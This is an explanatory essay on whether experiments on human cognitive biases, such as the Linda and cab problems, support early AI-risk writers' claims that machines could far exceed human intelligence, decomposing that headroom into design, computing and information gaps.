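# Human cognitive biases as evidence that intelligence could go far above the human level

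## Cognitive biases and the dispute over what they show

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated standard, such as the rules of probability. It is systematic because most people err in the same direction, and psychologists can predict the error before running the experiment. By contrast, when a hundred people guess the length of a table, some guess too long and some too short, and the errors partly cancel. Since the early 1970s psychologists have identified dozens of these biases. Early writers on the risks of artificial intelligence took them as a sign that human thinking falls far short of the best possible, and that machines could therefore come to reason much better than people. How far the biases support that conclusion depends on what causes them and on what counts as an error. Psychologists and philosophers have argued over both questions for more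 than forty years.

Many explanations of the errors start from heuristics, which are simple rules for judging or choosing that leave out part of the available information. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explained the idea by an analogy with eyesight in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the paper that set the pattern for this research. People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it. This rule has some validity, because the more distant things in any one scene look less sharp. But it leads people to overestimate distances on hazy days and underestimate them on very clear days. Tversky and Kahneman held that people judge probabilities in much the same way, with rules that usually work well but sometimes lead to severe errors.

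### The Linda problem

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described a fictitious woman named Linda to 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to mark the more probable of two statements: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent of them chose the second statement.

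The woman cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. Suppose that 1,000 women fit the description and 20 of them are bank tellers. The feminist bank tellers are all among those 20, so there can be at most 20 of them. In general, a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Psychologists call the students' mistake the conjunction fallacy.

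The proposed cause is a heuristic named representativeness, which means judging how probable something is by how well it matches a mental picture. Tversky and Kahneman had asked 88 other students how closely Linda resembled the typical member of various groups. Most put feminists first, feminist bank tellers next and plain bank tellers last. Adding feminism to the job improves the likeness, although it can only shrink the group. When students ranked a list of eight statements about Linda by probability, their average ranking followed the ranking by resemblance almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.98. (This longer list is the source of another figure in circulation. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a survey by an early writer on AI risk, gives the error rate as 89% of 88 students.)

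Training in statistics helped people avoid the conjunction fallacy. Among 64 graduate students in the social sciences who had taken several statistics courses, 36% committed it on a version of the Linda question that asked for probability ratings. Expertise in the subject did not help much. Tversky and Kahneman gave practising physicians short case histories and asked them to rank lists of symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely partial paralysis. Physicians tended to rank the two symptoms together as more probable than the paralysis alone, and across five such problems they made this error an average of 91% of the time. Critics have since disputed how people understand the Linda question.

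### A base-rate problem

A base rate is how common something is in general, before considering evidence about a particular case. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) opens with a problem about a cab in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness identifies the cab as Green. When the court tests him in similar light, he names either colour correctly 80% of the time. The task is to estimate the probability that the cab was Green.

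Across three studies with 147 people in all, the median and most common answers were both 80%, the witness's accuracy. That is too high. If the witness looked at 100 of the city's cabs, he would correctly call 12 of the 15 Green cabs green and wrongly call 17 of the 85 Blue cabs green. Only 12 of his 29 reports of a Green cab would be true, so the correct answer is about 41%.

The general method is Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that combines a base rate with new evidence. In its odds form it reads:

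posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the testimony, 0.15 to 0.85. The likelihood ratio is how much more often the witness reports green when the cab is Green than when it is Blue, 0.80 to 0.20. Multiplying the two gives odds of 12 to 17, or again a probability of 41%. The testimony raises the probability considerably, from 15% to 41%. It stays below 50% because Blue cabs are so common that even a fairly reliable witness makes more false reports of Green cabs than true ones.

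The same structure appears in medicine. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) describes a 1978 experiment in which physicians read about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. They were asked how likely a person with a positive result is to have the disease. Only 18% gave the accepted answer of 2%, while 45% said 95%. *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, in Science News, explains the answer using counts. Testing 1,000 people produces about 50 false alarms and one true case, and 1/51 is 1.96%. (This assumes that the test never misses a sick person, which the question doesn't specify.) In a study published in 2014, Harvard researchers put the question to 61 doctors, hospital staff and medical students, and 14 got it right.

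People understand base rates but can neglect them when they have a description of a person. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974, one group heard that 100 personality sketches described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and another group heard the reverse. Without a sketch, the groups correctly put the chance that a person was an engineer at 70% and 30% respectively. After reading a sketch, the two groups gave nearly the same answers. Both answered 50% for a married man of high ability whose colleagues liked him, though this description was written to give no clue to his profession.

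Representativeness may explain the answers about engineers and lawyers, but it fits the cab problem poorly, because a witness's report does not resemble anything. Bar-Hillel proposed instead that people rank information by how relevant it seems and let the more relevant information override the less relevant. In an earlier study that she cites, subjects read arguments for using the base rate, the witness or both. Half chose the argument that only the witness mattered, although the correct argument was among those they had read.

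### What makes an answer correct

A normative standard is the rule that settles which answer counts as correct. The standard for the Linda problem assumes very little. Because all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers, logic alone implies that they cannot outnumber bank tellers, and it follows that Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman stressed in 1983 that, outside random sampling, probability theory does not fix the probability of an uncertain event and only limits how a person's probabilities may relate to one another. A student may think it 1% or 60% likely that Linda is a bank teller, as long as the student's figure for feminist bank teller is no higher.

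The cab problem has a single expected answer, which depends on assumptions. The calculation assumes that a Green cab is no more accident-prone than a Blue one, and that the witness was as accurate on the night as in the court's test. If Green cabs had twice the accident rate, the same arithmetic would give 59%. Calling 80% a mistake therefore requires accepting these assumptions as well as Bayes' rule.

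The standard for choices, as opposed to beliefs, is expected utility. For each option, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then takes the option with the highest total. In one version of the Linda problem, the students chose which statement to bet on, imagining that they would win $10 if it was true. Suppose the chance that Linda is a bank teller is 5% and the chance that she is a feminist bank teller is 4%. The bets are then worth 50 cents and 40 cents on average. No consistent probabilities can make the second bet worth more, because it wins only if the first would win too. Still, 56% of 60 students chose the second bet.

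A common defence of such consistency rules is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay a little for each swap, keeps trading in a circle and loses money on every swap. Gigerenzer (2024) describes this argument in *The rationality wars* but disputes that it happens to real people.

One can also judge a way of thinking by how often its answers are true or how well its choices turn out. This standard can lead to a different judgment than the others. A person who is 90% sure that Linda is a bank teller and 80% sure that she is a feminist bank teller breaks no law of probability but may be badly wrong about both.

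### Three schools

The research that Tversky and Kahneman began is called the heuristics-and-biases programme. Researchers find a problem on which a suspected heuristic and a rule of logic or probability give different answers, then see which one people follow. Besides representativeness, the 1974 paper describes two other heuristics. Availability is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and anchoring is estimating a quantity by adjusting from a number already at hand. In a test of availability, students guessed that four pages of a novel would contain about 13 seven-letter words ending in "ing" but only about 5 with "n" as the sixth letter, though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Researchers in the programme accept the rules of probability as the standard and attribute the discrepancy to the mind, though the 1974 paper calls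 heuristics generally quite useful. Their outlook differed from that of earlier research. A 1967 review of 110 studies had found the laws of statistics a good first approximation to how people draw inferences.

A rival tradition goes back to Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist who introduced the term bounded rationality. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, present Simon as holding that a theory of good reasoning has to start from what a mind can do and how its surroundings are arranged. In chess, a best move exists in every position, but no person or computer can work through all the possibilities to find it in a reasonable time, so every player relies on approximate methods. One of Simon's examples of such a method is satisficing. A person looking for a flat decides in advance what would be good enough, views flats one at a time,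 and takes the first that passes. The person doesn't need a list of all the flats in the city or an estimate of what the next viewing might turn up, but may well miss a better flat.

From the 1990s Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues in Germany built on Simon's work under the name of ecological rationality. They judge a heuristic by how well it fits the environment where people use it. When someone has to say which of two cities is larger and has heard of only one, choosing the familiar name is a good bet, because people hear about large cities more often than small ones. The rule is no help when fame has no bearing on the answer. Much of the school's work tests rules of this kind, such as take-the-best, which uses a single clue to decide between two options. Gigerenzer argues that many supposed biases serve people well in practice. He would apply the standards of probability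 and expected utility only to "small worlds" such as lotteries, where every possible outcome is known in advance.

Resource rationality, which the cognitive scientists Thomas Griffiths and Falk Lieder have done much to develop, keeps the idea of a best answer but takes into account the time and computation needed to reach it. The best strategy is the one with the highest expected benefit after subtracting a penalty for the resources it uses, so a quick strategy that is slightly off can beat an exact but slow one. On this view, a bias may result from using limited resources sensibly, and proponents have tried to explain anchoring as the result of ceasing to refine an estimate early. Todd and Gigerenzer had already objected to an older, related approach, which they call optimisation under constraints, because working out the ideal moment to stop thinking can take more knowledge and computation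 than the original problem. Griffiths and Lieder do not assume that people perform that calculation each time, since learning or evolution may have settled on a good strategy beforehand.

Whether errors like these show that much better minds are possible depends partly on which of the three schools is right. If the heuristics-and-biases programme is right, a reasoner who applied the conjunction rule and Bayes' rule wherever they fit would outdo most people without knowing anything more about Linda or the cabs. Gigerenzer and Todd would expect that reasoner to gain much less outside the laboratory. If people already make good use of limited computing power, better judgement may have to come from having more of it. The errors also don't show how much better a whole mind could be, or at which tasks, since even a pocket calculator can produce the 41% in the cab problem.

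## How early AI risk writers made the argument

Much of the early writing that linked human biases to machine intelligence came from people connected with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They usually listed ways a machine could have an advantage over a person, such as speed or memory, and included faulty human reasoning as one entry. The entry was often a single paragraph, and none of the writers estimated how much a machine would gain by avoiding the errors.

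### What counted as a fault

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, listed ten advantages that artificial minds would probably have over human ones. One was "freedom from evolutionary misoptimizations", meaning freedom from traits that helped our ancestors reproduce but now conflict with people's stated goals. His examples were tastes in food, dislike of exercise and boredom with tax forms, which people would adjust if they could edit their own minds. These examples involve conflicting motives, so they have little to do with the errors in judging probability that people make in the Linda and cab problems.

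Yudkowsky put avoiding slips in reasoning on a separate list of things that ordinary computer programs already did better than people. A program can carry out a long task without the mistakes people make when they get distracted or run out of short-term memory. He added that a real AI might not inherit this advantage, because it would be far more complex than an ordinary program. He thought generalising from one to the other was as unsafe as generalising from an amoeba to a human.

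Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), called their entry "improved rationality". They contrasted Homo economicus, economists' imaginary person who pursues consistent goals in the best available way, with Homer Simpson, who they thought was closer to real people. Their examples were again mostly about self-control, such as Homo economicus's ability to keep to a diet or finish a tedious plan.

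Muehlhauser had been more explicit about belief a year earlier, in *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011), a short chapter of an online book. He wrote that human brains do nothing like optimal belief formation, and he proposed building machines that approximate optimal Bayesian decision networks. Such a network stores probabilities for a set of connected facts, revises them by Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. With many connected facts, the exact calculation can take more computing power than any machine has, so Muehlhauser specified "computable approximations". People's heuristics may be approximations too, and he did not explain why the machine's would be better. He called the Bayesian design a leading approach, but the most capable AI systems of 2026 use a different design.

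The fullest treatment was *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), in which Kaj Sotala, then at the University of Helsinki, surveyed the ways a mind running on a computer might outdo a human one. He sorted the advantages into four groups and called the last "human handicaps". Some handicaps come from limited computing power, or from assumptions that no longer hold. For example, people asked how much a company will grow in five years tend to answer an easier question, how fast it has grown so far. Unless they stop to think, they leave out the reasons growth might slow. A digital mind might edit the rule that produces the quick answer, or at least check the answer before accepting it.

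Sotala also wrote that people tend to treat all minds as human. They do this with God as well as with AI, even when told not to, and would therefore mispredict machines, though machines might at first be just as bad at predicting people. People may also have evolved to hold beliefs that win them allies, such as confidence in their own success, whether or not the beliefs are true. If this distortion is strong enough, he wrote, a mind without it could be "immensely more effective" at finding correct theories. This is the strongest claim in any of the lists about the benefits of being free from bias, but Sotala left open whether the distortion is that strong.

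Overconfidence and hindsight bias, the feeling on learning an outcome that it was predictable all along, are both weaker in people with higher general intelligence. Sotala took this as a sign that limited computing power causes at least some of these errors. However, the same pattern would appear if more intelligent people had simply learned better methods. If Sotala's explanation is right, a machine might need more computing power than a brain to reason better, whereas under the other explanation good methods might be enough.

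### How much weight the biases carried

The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages of digital minds in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and freedom from bias is not among them. Five concern hardware, including speed, storage and the number of computing elements, and five concern software, including easy editing, copying and memory sharing. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, reproduces the list on its web page *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

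| List | Speed | Size | Copying | Faults in human thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | Yes | Yes | No, but minds could share memories and skills | Conflicts of motive |
| *Plenty of Room Above Us*, 2011 | Yes | Yes | No | Poor belief formation and poor pursuit of goals |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inconsistent goals and weak self-control |
| Sotala, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Faulty heuristics, human-centred assumptions, socially useful beliefs |
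| Bostrom, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

Bostrom's nearest equivalent is the advantage of new mental modules. People see without effort because the brain has dedicated machinery for vision, but they have to do engineering, programming and business strategy with general-purpose thinking, which he calls clunky. An AI with dedicated machinery for those subjects would have a big advantage. Yudkowsky made a similar suggestion in 2002 when he compared a human programmer to a painter without a visual cortex. Both argued that human minds lack useful parts, which could be true even if people had no biases such as the conjunction fallacy.

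The writers put figures on several of the other advantages. Muehlhauser noted that nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second, and that a machine can send them about four million times faster. Yudkowsky calculated that the prefrontal cortex had grown sixfold, relative to what would be expected in a primate of our size, in the five million years between Australopithecus and modern humans. When he wrote, computing power was doubling every 18 months, so it would grow sixfold in 3.9 years. Sotala pointed out that a mind running only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month of thinking time every year.

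Sotala's best evidence that better methods matter came from software engineering. On a production planning benchmark, performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. But the 1988 programs were poor because programmers had not yet found better ones, and it doesn't follow that human heuristics are nearly as poor.

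These writers' main reason for expecting machines to pass the human level also did not depend on biases. Yudkowsky thought it would be too great a coincidence for the first species able to study the question to be exactly at the limit of possible intelligence. Muehlhauser called the human level an accidental marker and attributed it to constraints such as slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal.

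In 2013 the philosopher John Danaher summarised Sotala's survey for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, to see whether it supported the claim that AI would have decisive advantages over people. He discussed hardware, self-improvement and cooperation, and mentioned the advantages of avoiding human biases but chose not to discuss them. He still judged the case reasonably powerful, though incomplete. Rejecting everything these writers said about biases would therefore answer only a small part of their case for much more capable machines.

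### Biases as a warning to forecasters

In his 2006 survey of biases, Yudkowsky used the same psychology to warn people who estimate the chances of global catastrophes that their estimates are likely to go wrong in predictable ways. He drew no conclusion about how intelligent a machine could be.

The conjunction fallacy mattered to Yudkowsky because it affects forecasts. At a congress on forecasting, one group of professional analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave higher estimates for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would be suspended that year. Yudkowsky feared that governments would likewise spend too much on vivid, specific threats and too little on defences that would work against many threats. He also cited a study in which the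 size of a disaster barely affected what people would pay to prevent it. Researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

In the survey, Yudkowsky introduces AI partly through a mistake of his own. People tend to assume that a technology with large benefits must have small risks. He recalled that when he first thought about future technologies, he expected the greatest benefits from AI and felt no anxiety about it. After working through the problems in detail, he expected about the same benefits but worried far more.

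This advice holds whether or not a much better mind is possible. An analyst can check an estimate against past cases, or ask a colleague to look for flaws in it, without becoming more intelligent. Yudkowsky also warned that learning about biases can make people's judgement worse, because it gives them more ways to dismiss arguments they already dislike.

### Early objections

Before the survey was published, Yudkowsky posted part of it to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and other future technology, during an argument over forecasts such as those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Richard Loosemore, who also worked on AI, objected that the students in the Linda experiment may have understood the question differently (Loosemore 2006, *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*). In ordinary conversation, a choice between "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" and "bank teller" suggests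 that the woman described only as a bank teller is not active in the movement. On that reading, the students made no error of logic. Loosemore thought their answers showed skill at interpreting incomplete questions, which he considered more sophisticated than calculating probabilities.

In a draft dated 31 August 2006, five days after Loosemore's message, Yudkowsky answers this reading with an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. Students chose one of three sequences and would win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of 125 students, 65% preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence is the shorter one with a green in front, so it can never appear without the shorter one, and it is only two-thirds as likely to start at any given point in the rolls. But it has a larger share of green, so it looks more typical of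 the die. This is good evidence that the fallacy does not depend wholly on how people read a sentence about Linda, though it does not show how many of the Linda answers came from Loosemore's reading.

Loosemore also discussed an experiment in which one group estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood, and gave higher figures. He suggested, as a hypothesis that still needed testing, that the first group had never thought of earthquakes and was judging only ordinary floods. This would explain how sensible people could arrive at these answers, but even if it is right, the first group overlooked one way the flood could happen. A reasoner who thought of more causes would have given a better estimate.

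He worried mainly about how people would build AI. A researcher who was sure that human thinking is badly designed, and that thinking should consist of probability calculations, might not notice that the mind does some things better than any such calculation. The risk was real, but Yudkowsky had already given a similar warning in 2002. He told designers who wanted to tidy up the human mind to do so with "a healthy dose of anxiety" about leaving out something important. His example was the part of the brain that recognises faces. Evidence from people with brain damage suggested that it also supports fine visual expertise in general, even though it looks like a special device with no use in a machine.

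Three years before his survey, Sotala presented the rival view on LessWrong, a forum about human rationality and AI. In his post *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?* (2009), he observed that discussions there usually treated human thinking as a makeshift that barely approximates the laws of probability. He described an alternative, that people may already make close to the best use of their brains, in which case nobody could do much better "without upgrading the hardware". His evidence was a 1996 simulation by Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein. In it, take-the-best, a rule that decides on a single clue, picked the larger of two German cities as accurately as methods that used far more information. Sotala added in a comment that he did not think human methods were anywhere near optimal, but he thought the alternative deserved more attention than it had received.

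One reader saw human mental shortcuts as evidence against the forecast that machines would overtake people at about the time computers matched the brain's processing speed. If the shortcuts save a great deal of computation, a machine that reasoned properly might need ten times the brain's power or more to cope with the real world. A related suggestion was that the first AI systems would also have to use shortcuts and would have biases of their own. On both views, machines could still end up far ahead of people, but they would need more computing power as well as a better method.

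Another comment concerned a theory that advanced AI systems would come to agree with one another. The theory relied on the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that two Bayesian reasoners who start from the same probabilities cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. The theorem may not apply to real machines if they have to use shortcuts.

One reader was also sceptical of the simulation. He or she pointed out that for any rule, someone can find a problem on which it excels, and asked how many problems the researchers had tried. They had tried one, though Sotala replied that later studies had tested such rules on other problems.

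Stefan Schubert returned to the dispute in a 2014 LessWrong post, *The Rationality Wars*, which shares its title with a later essay by Gigerenzer. He called the belief that people are massively flawed something of a cornerstone of the LessWrong community. He also noticed that the people with the lowest opinion of human reasoning have the most hope of improving it, though he added that Kahneman seemed to think improvement was hard in practice.

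Schubert was writing about people. Even someone who thinks people reason as well as their brains allow can expect a machine with more computing power to reason better. A method that takes too much work for a person to learn or use may still be practical for a machine.

He sided with Tversky and Kahneman, partly because of an argument by the psychologist Keith Stanovich. Some intelligent people consistently avoid the conjunction fallacy and similar errors, which suggests that the conventional answers are correct. This evidence helps the argument about machines less than it seems to, because if some people already get the answers right, the experiments measure the gap between typical people and the best people, not how far a machine could surpass the best.

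Schubert thought parts of the dispute were only about the word "rationality", and that the real question was whether more reliable methods of thinking exist. *Ending the Rationality Wars*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Richard Samuels and colleagues, had already argued that the two sides disagreed less than their heated exchanges suggested. LessWrong users reconciled them in another way, by separating the standard for grading a decision from the procedure for making it. A shopper can sensibly choose by a rule of thumb, and an observer can still use expected utility to judge how well the rule works. This answers the complaint that nobody could do the full calculation in a shop, but it leaves open how much better than the rule of thumb any workable procedure would be.

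By 2012, at least some of these writers knew the rival view, and Sotala included part of it in his survey. Citing a 2009 paper by Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton, he allowed that some biases may come from procedures that work as well as possible with the human brain's computing power. He replied that a digital mind can obtain more computing power and rewrite its procedures to use it. This answers the position he had described in 2009, in which hardware was the limit. It also makes the advantage depend on hardware, which he acknowledged later in the survey by listing overcoming biases among the benefits that better hardware would greatly strengthen.

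The subtitle of Gigerenzer and Brighton's paper, *Why Biased Minds Make Better Inferences*, is a bolder claim than the one Sotala answered. If a simple rule is sometimes more accurate because it ignores information, then in those cases even a very fast machine would gain nothing by switching to a rule that uses all the information. Sotala did not discuss that possibility. Gigerenzer later described the dispute as one between three pictures of human nature: Homo economicus, Homer Simpson and Homo heuristicus, the skilled user of simple rules. Muehlhauser and Salamon's entry includes only the first two and leaves out Gigerenzer's school.

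## The inference step by step, and four things that headroom can mean

None of the early writers set out the argument from biases step by step, so any list of its premises is a reconstruction. It seems to need four:

1. People depart systematically from normative standards, such as the rules of probability.
2. These departures make people less successful at what they are trying to do.
3. A differently built mind could avoid them at an affordable price.
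4. Avoiding them would bring large gains on many tasks that matter.

If all four premises hold, machines could far surpass people. The Linda and cab experiments support only premise 1. Someone can break a rule of probability and lose almost nothing. In the example of the $10 bets on Linda, a student who picks the worse bet gives up only 10 cents on average. That is a cost, as premise 2 requires, but it is far smaller than the gains in premise 4.

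The time needed to avoid an error also varies enormously. The cab problem takes a few seconds with a calculator. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes a chess program that is sure to choose the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

Small improvements can also become very hard to achieve. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes the "intelligence fizzle" position, which holds that most interesting tasks need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain in performance. If every extra point on a test doubled the computing power required, ten points would take about 1,000 times as much and twenty points about a million times. Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence against this position. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*,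 so gains in intelligence did not become exponentially harder for natural selection to produce.

### Three gaps and what remains

Headroom is the distance between human performance on a task and the best performance possible on it. Four scores on the same task divide it into parts. Each is an average over so many attempts that luck evens out:

- S0 is what people score now.
- S1 is the best score any method could reach with the data and computing power a person has.
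- S2 is the best score with the same data and unlimited computing power.
- S3 is the best score with unlimited computing power and unlimited data.

No score on this list can be lower than the one before it, because a method can always leave extra resources unused. The design gap is S1 − S0, the computing gap is S2 − S1 and the information gap is S3 − S2. Together they make up the headroom, S3 − S0. Any distance from S3 to a perfect score is irreducible error, which no reasoner can remove. "Unlimited data" must mean facts that exist when the reasoner answers. Otherwise a reasoner could make any forecast perfect by waiting for the outcome.

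S1 is close to what Russell and Subramanian call bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment. S1 includes the resources needed to run a method but not the work of discovering it, which a designer does only once. The method also does not have to be one that a person could learn.

In an invented example, a doctor reads the records of 100 patients and predicts which of them will be back in hospital within a year.

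| Forecast | Correct out of 100 | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor (S0) | 70 | |
| Best method with the doctor's data and computing power (S1) | 76 | 6 (design gap) |
| Best method with unlimited computing power (S2) | 80 | 4 (computing gap) |
| Best method with unlimited data as well (S3) | 92 | 12 (information gap) |
| Perfect score | 100 | 8 (irreducible error) |

The design gap might exist because the doctor gives too much weight to a striking story in the notes, when a short scoring rule would do better with no more work. Closing the computing gap might mean comparing each patient with every past case in every combination of symptoms. Closing the information gap would require new blood tests or home visits. The last eight errors come from events such as road accidents, which nothing about the patient today could reveal. The doctor makes 30 mistakes, so the headroom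 is 22 points, of which better reasoning from the same records with the same effort would gain only 6.

The gaps limit people for reasons that need not apply to machines. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, notes that a person learns from less than a million hours of experience, has one brain of fixed power and cannot copy its contents into another. The language model GPT-3 trained on text that would take more than 5,000 years to speak aloud. Griffiths's example of limited computing power is the Rubik's cube. Twenty moves are enough to solve it from any position, but a lookup table of the shortest solutions would be enormous. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet. All the information is visible on the cube, so the information gap is zero. The computing gap probably accounts for most of the 30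 extra moves, though a better booklet might save some.

### What a list of biases leaves out

A psychologist could find that the doctor neglects base rates without learning any of the scores below the table's first row. Doctors with the same bias in another hospital might also score 70, but with a best possible score of 73.

The cab problem shows that the size of an error is a poor guide to its consequences. People put the chance of a Green cab at 80% when the answer is 41%. Suppose they had to name the colour after many such accidents and scored a point for each correct answer. Someone who always believed the witness would be right 80% of the time. The best policy is to always say "Blue", since Blue remains more likely even after the witness says "Green", and it is right 85% of the time. Neglecting the base rate therefore loses five points per 100 accidents. It would lose none if the city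 had equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs, and 19 if 99% of the cabs were Blue.

Always saying "Blue" would be a terrible policy in a city of Green cabs, so "the best score" makes sense only for a stated mix of cases. Dominitz and Manski (2025) stress in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that there is almost never a rule that is best whatever the true state of the world, a general point they take from a statistics textbook.

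We also can't tell from a bias's name which gap it belongs to. A doctor may neglect base rates because nobody taught her to use them, which is a design fault. She may lack the time to combine them with everything else in the notes, which is a limit on computing power. Or she may not know the base rate because she never hears what happened to past patients. Laboratory experiments usually rule out the last explanation by stating the base rate, but people outside the laboratory are seldom told it.

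Even the number of mistakes is a poor guide. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, note that being right 55% of the time is a striking success for someone predicting whether a share will rise and a miserable failure for someone predicting the movement of the Earth. They measure how far a forecast has got from a naive guess towards the best forecast possible with the same information:

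completeness = (naive error − actual error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

If coin flips would get 50 of the doctor's 100 patients right, her completeness is 20/30, or 67%. Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to economists' theories of human behaviour. A leading theory of how people value lotteries left a large error, but it was 95% complete, so almost all of that error was noise. The best theory they tested of how people try to imitate random sequences was only 24% complete. They needed many outcomes from identical cases to estimate the lowest possible error. Few real jobs provide these, so S2 is usually unknown.

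S3 is harder still to establish. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, examined why hundreds of researchers had failed to predict teenagers' school grades well from thousands of facts about their childhoods. They split the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

prediction error = variation among people with identical records + squared distance between the prediction and those people's true average

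They call the first part irreducible error and the second learning error. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 and reported 1.75. That term he had moved his online school lessons to the basement, where he often played video games. The researchers' data stopped at age 9, six years earlier, so no method could have learned about the move from them.

Yan and Rahal object in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) that an error is irreducible only relative to the information someone has. Richer records might have shown that Charles was likely to drift towards video games. The error that Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible therefore combines error due to the information gap with error that no data could remove. Yan and Rahal argue that nobody can tell how much of each there is, because nobody can know that they have measured everything relevant.

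More data of the same kind may not narrow the information gap. Suppose 70% of people answer a survey and half of those say yes. The share of yes answers in the whole population could be anything from 35%, if everyone who didn't answer would have said no, to 65%, if they would all have said yes. Surveying a million more people with the same response rate leaves that range just as wide. Dominitz and Manski use this result to argue that a forecaster needs either a different kind of data or a believable assumption about the missing answers. They see no sign that current machine-learning systems will be better than people at finding such assumptions.

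### From one task to general intelligence

Headroom differs greatly between the many tasks that premise 4 covers. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) observes that a program that plays checkers perfectly cannot get any better at it. A claim about general intelligence needs an average across tasks, which depends on how much weight each task gets.

The best-known proposal comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be any task that responds to an agent's actions and pays it rewards, provided that a computer program can describe the task. Their formula is:

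Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does very well in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the others.

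The top score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every environment that could have produced its experience and every future that could follow. No computer can run it. Legg and Hutter did not know how a person would score, but suggested it might be "not that high" compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain specialises in processing signals from the human senses. They also left computing power out of their measure. In their example, a rat that could think as well as a human would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. The distance between a person and AIXI therefore combines the design gap and the computing gap, and anyone making the argument from biases needs to separate them.

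Some early writers on AI risk adopted this idea of intelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) accepted the verbal definition but considered the formula only a first step, partly because it treats the agent as separate from a physical world in which computing is limited and uses resources.

The weights are a more serious problem. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that the simpler ones determine nearly the whole score. Dominitz and Manski know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real. Complexity also depends on the programming language used to describe the environment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a contrived choice of language can make AIXI score close to the minimum,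 or make any strategy a computer can follow score close to the maximum. Such a language gives a very short description to a world that permanently cuts off all reward from any agent that departs from the favoured strategy. Nobody would pick such a language in good faith, but the proof shows that the formula alone does not settle who is more intelligent.

Giving every possible problem equal weight doesn't help, because the design gap would then vanish. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, any two methods of searching for good solutions perform equally well on average over all possible problems. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), notes that most of those problems look nothing like the ones in our universe.

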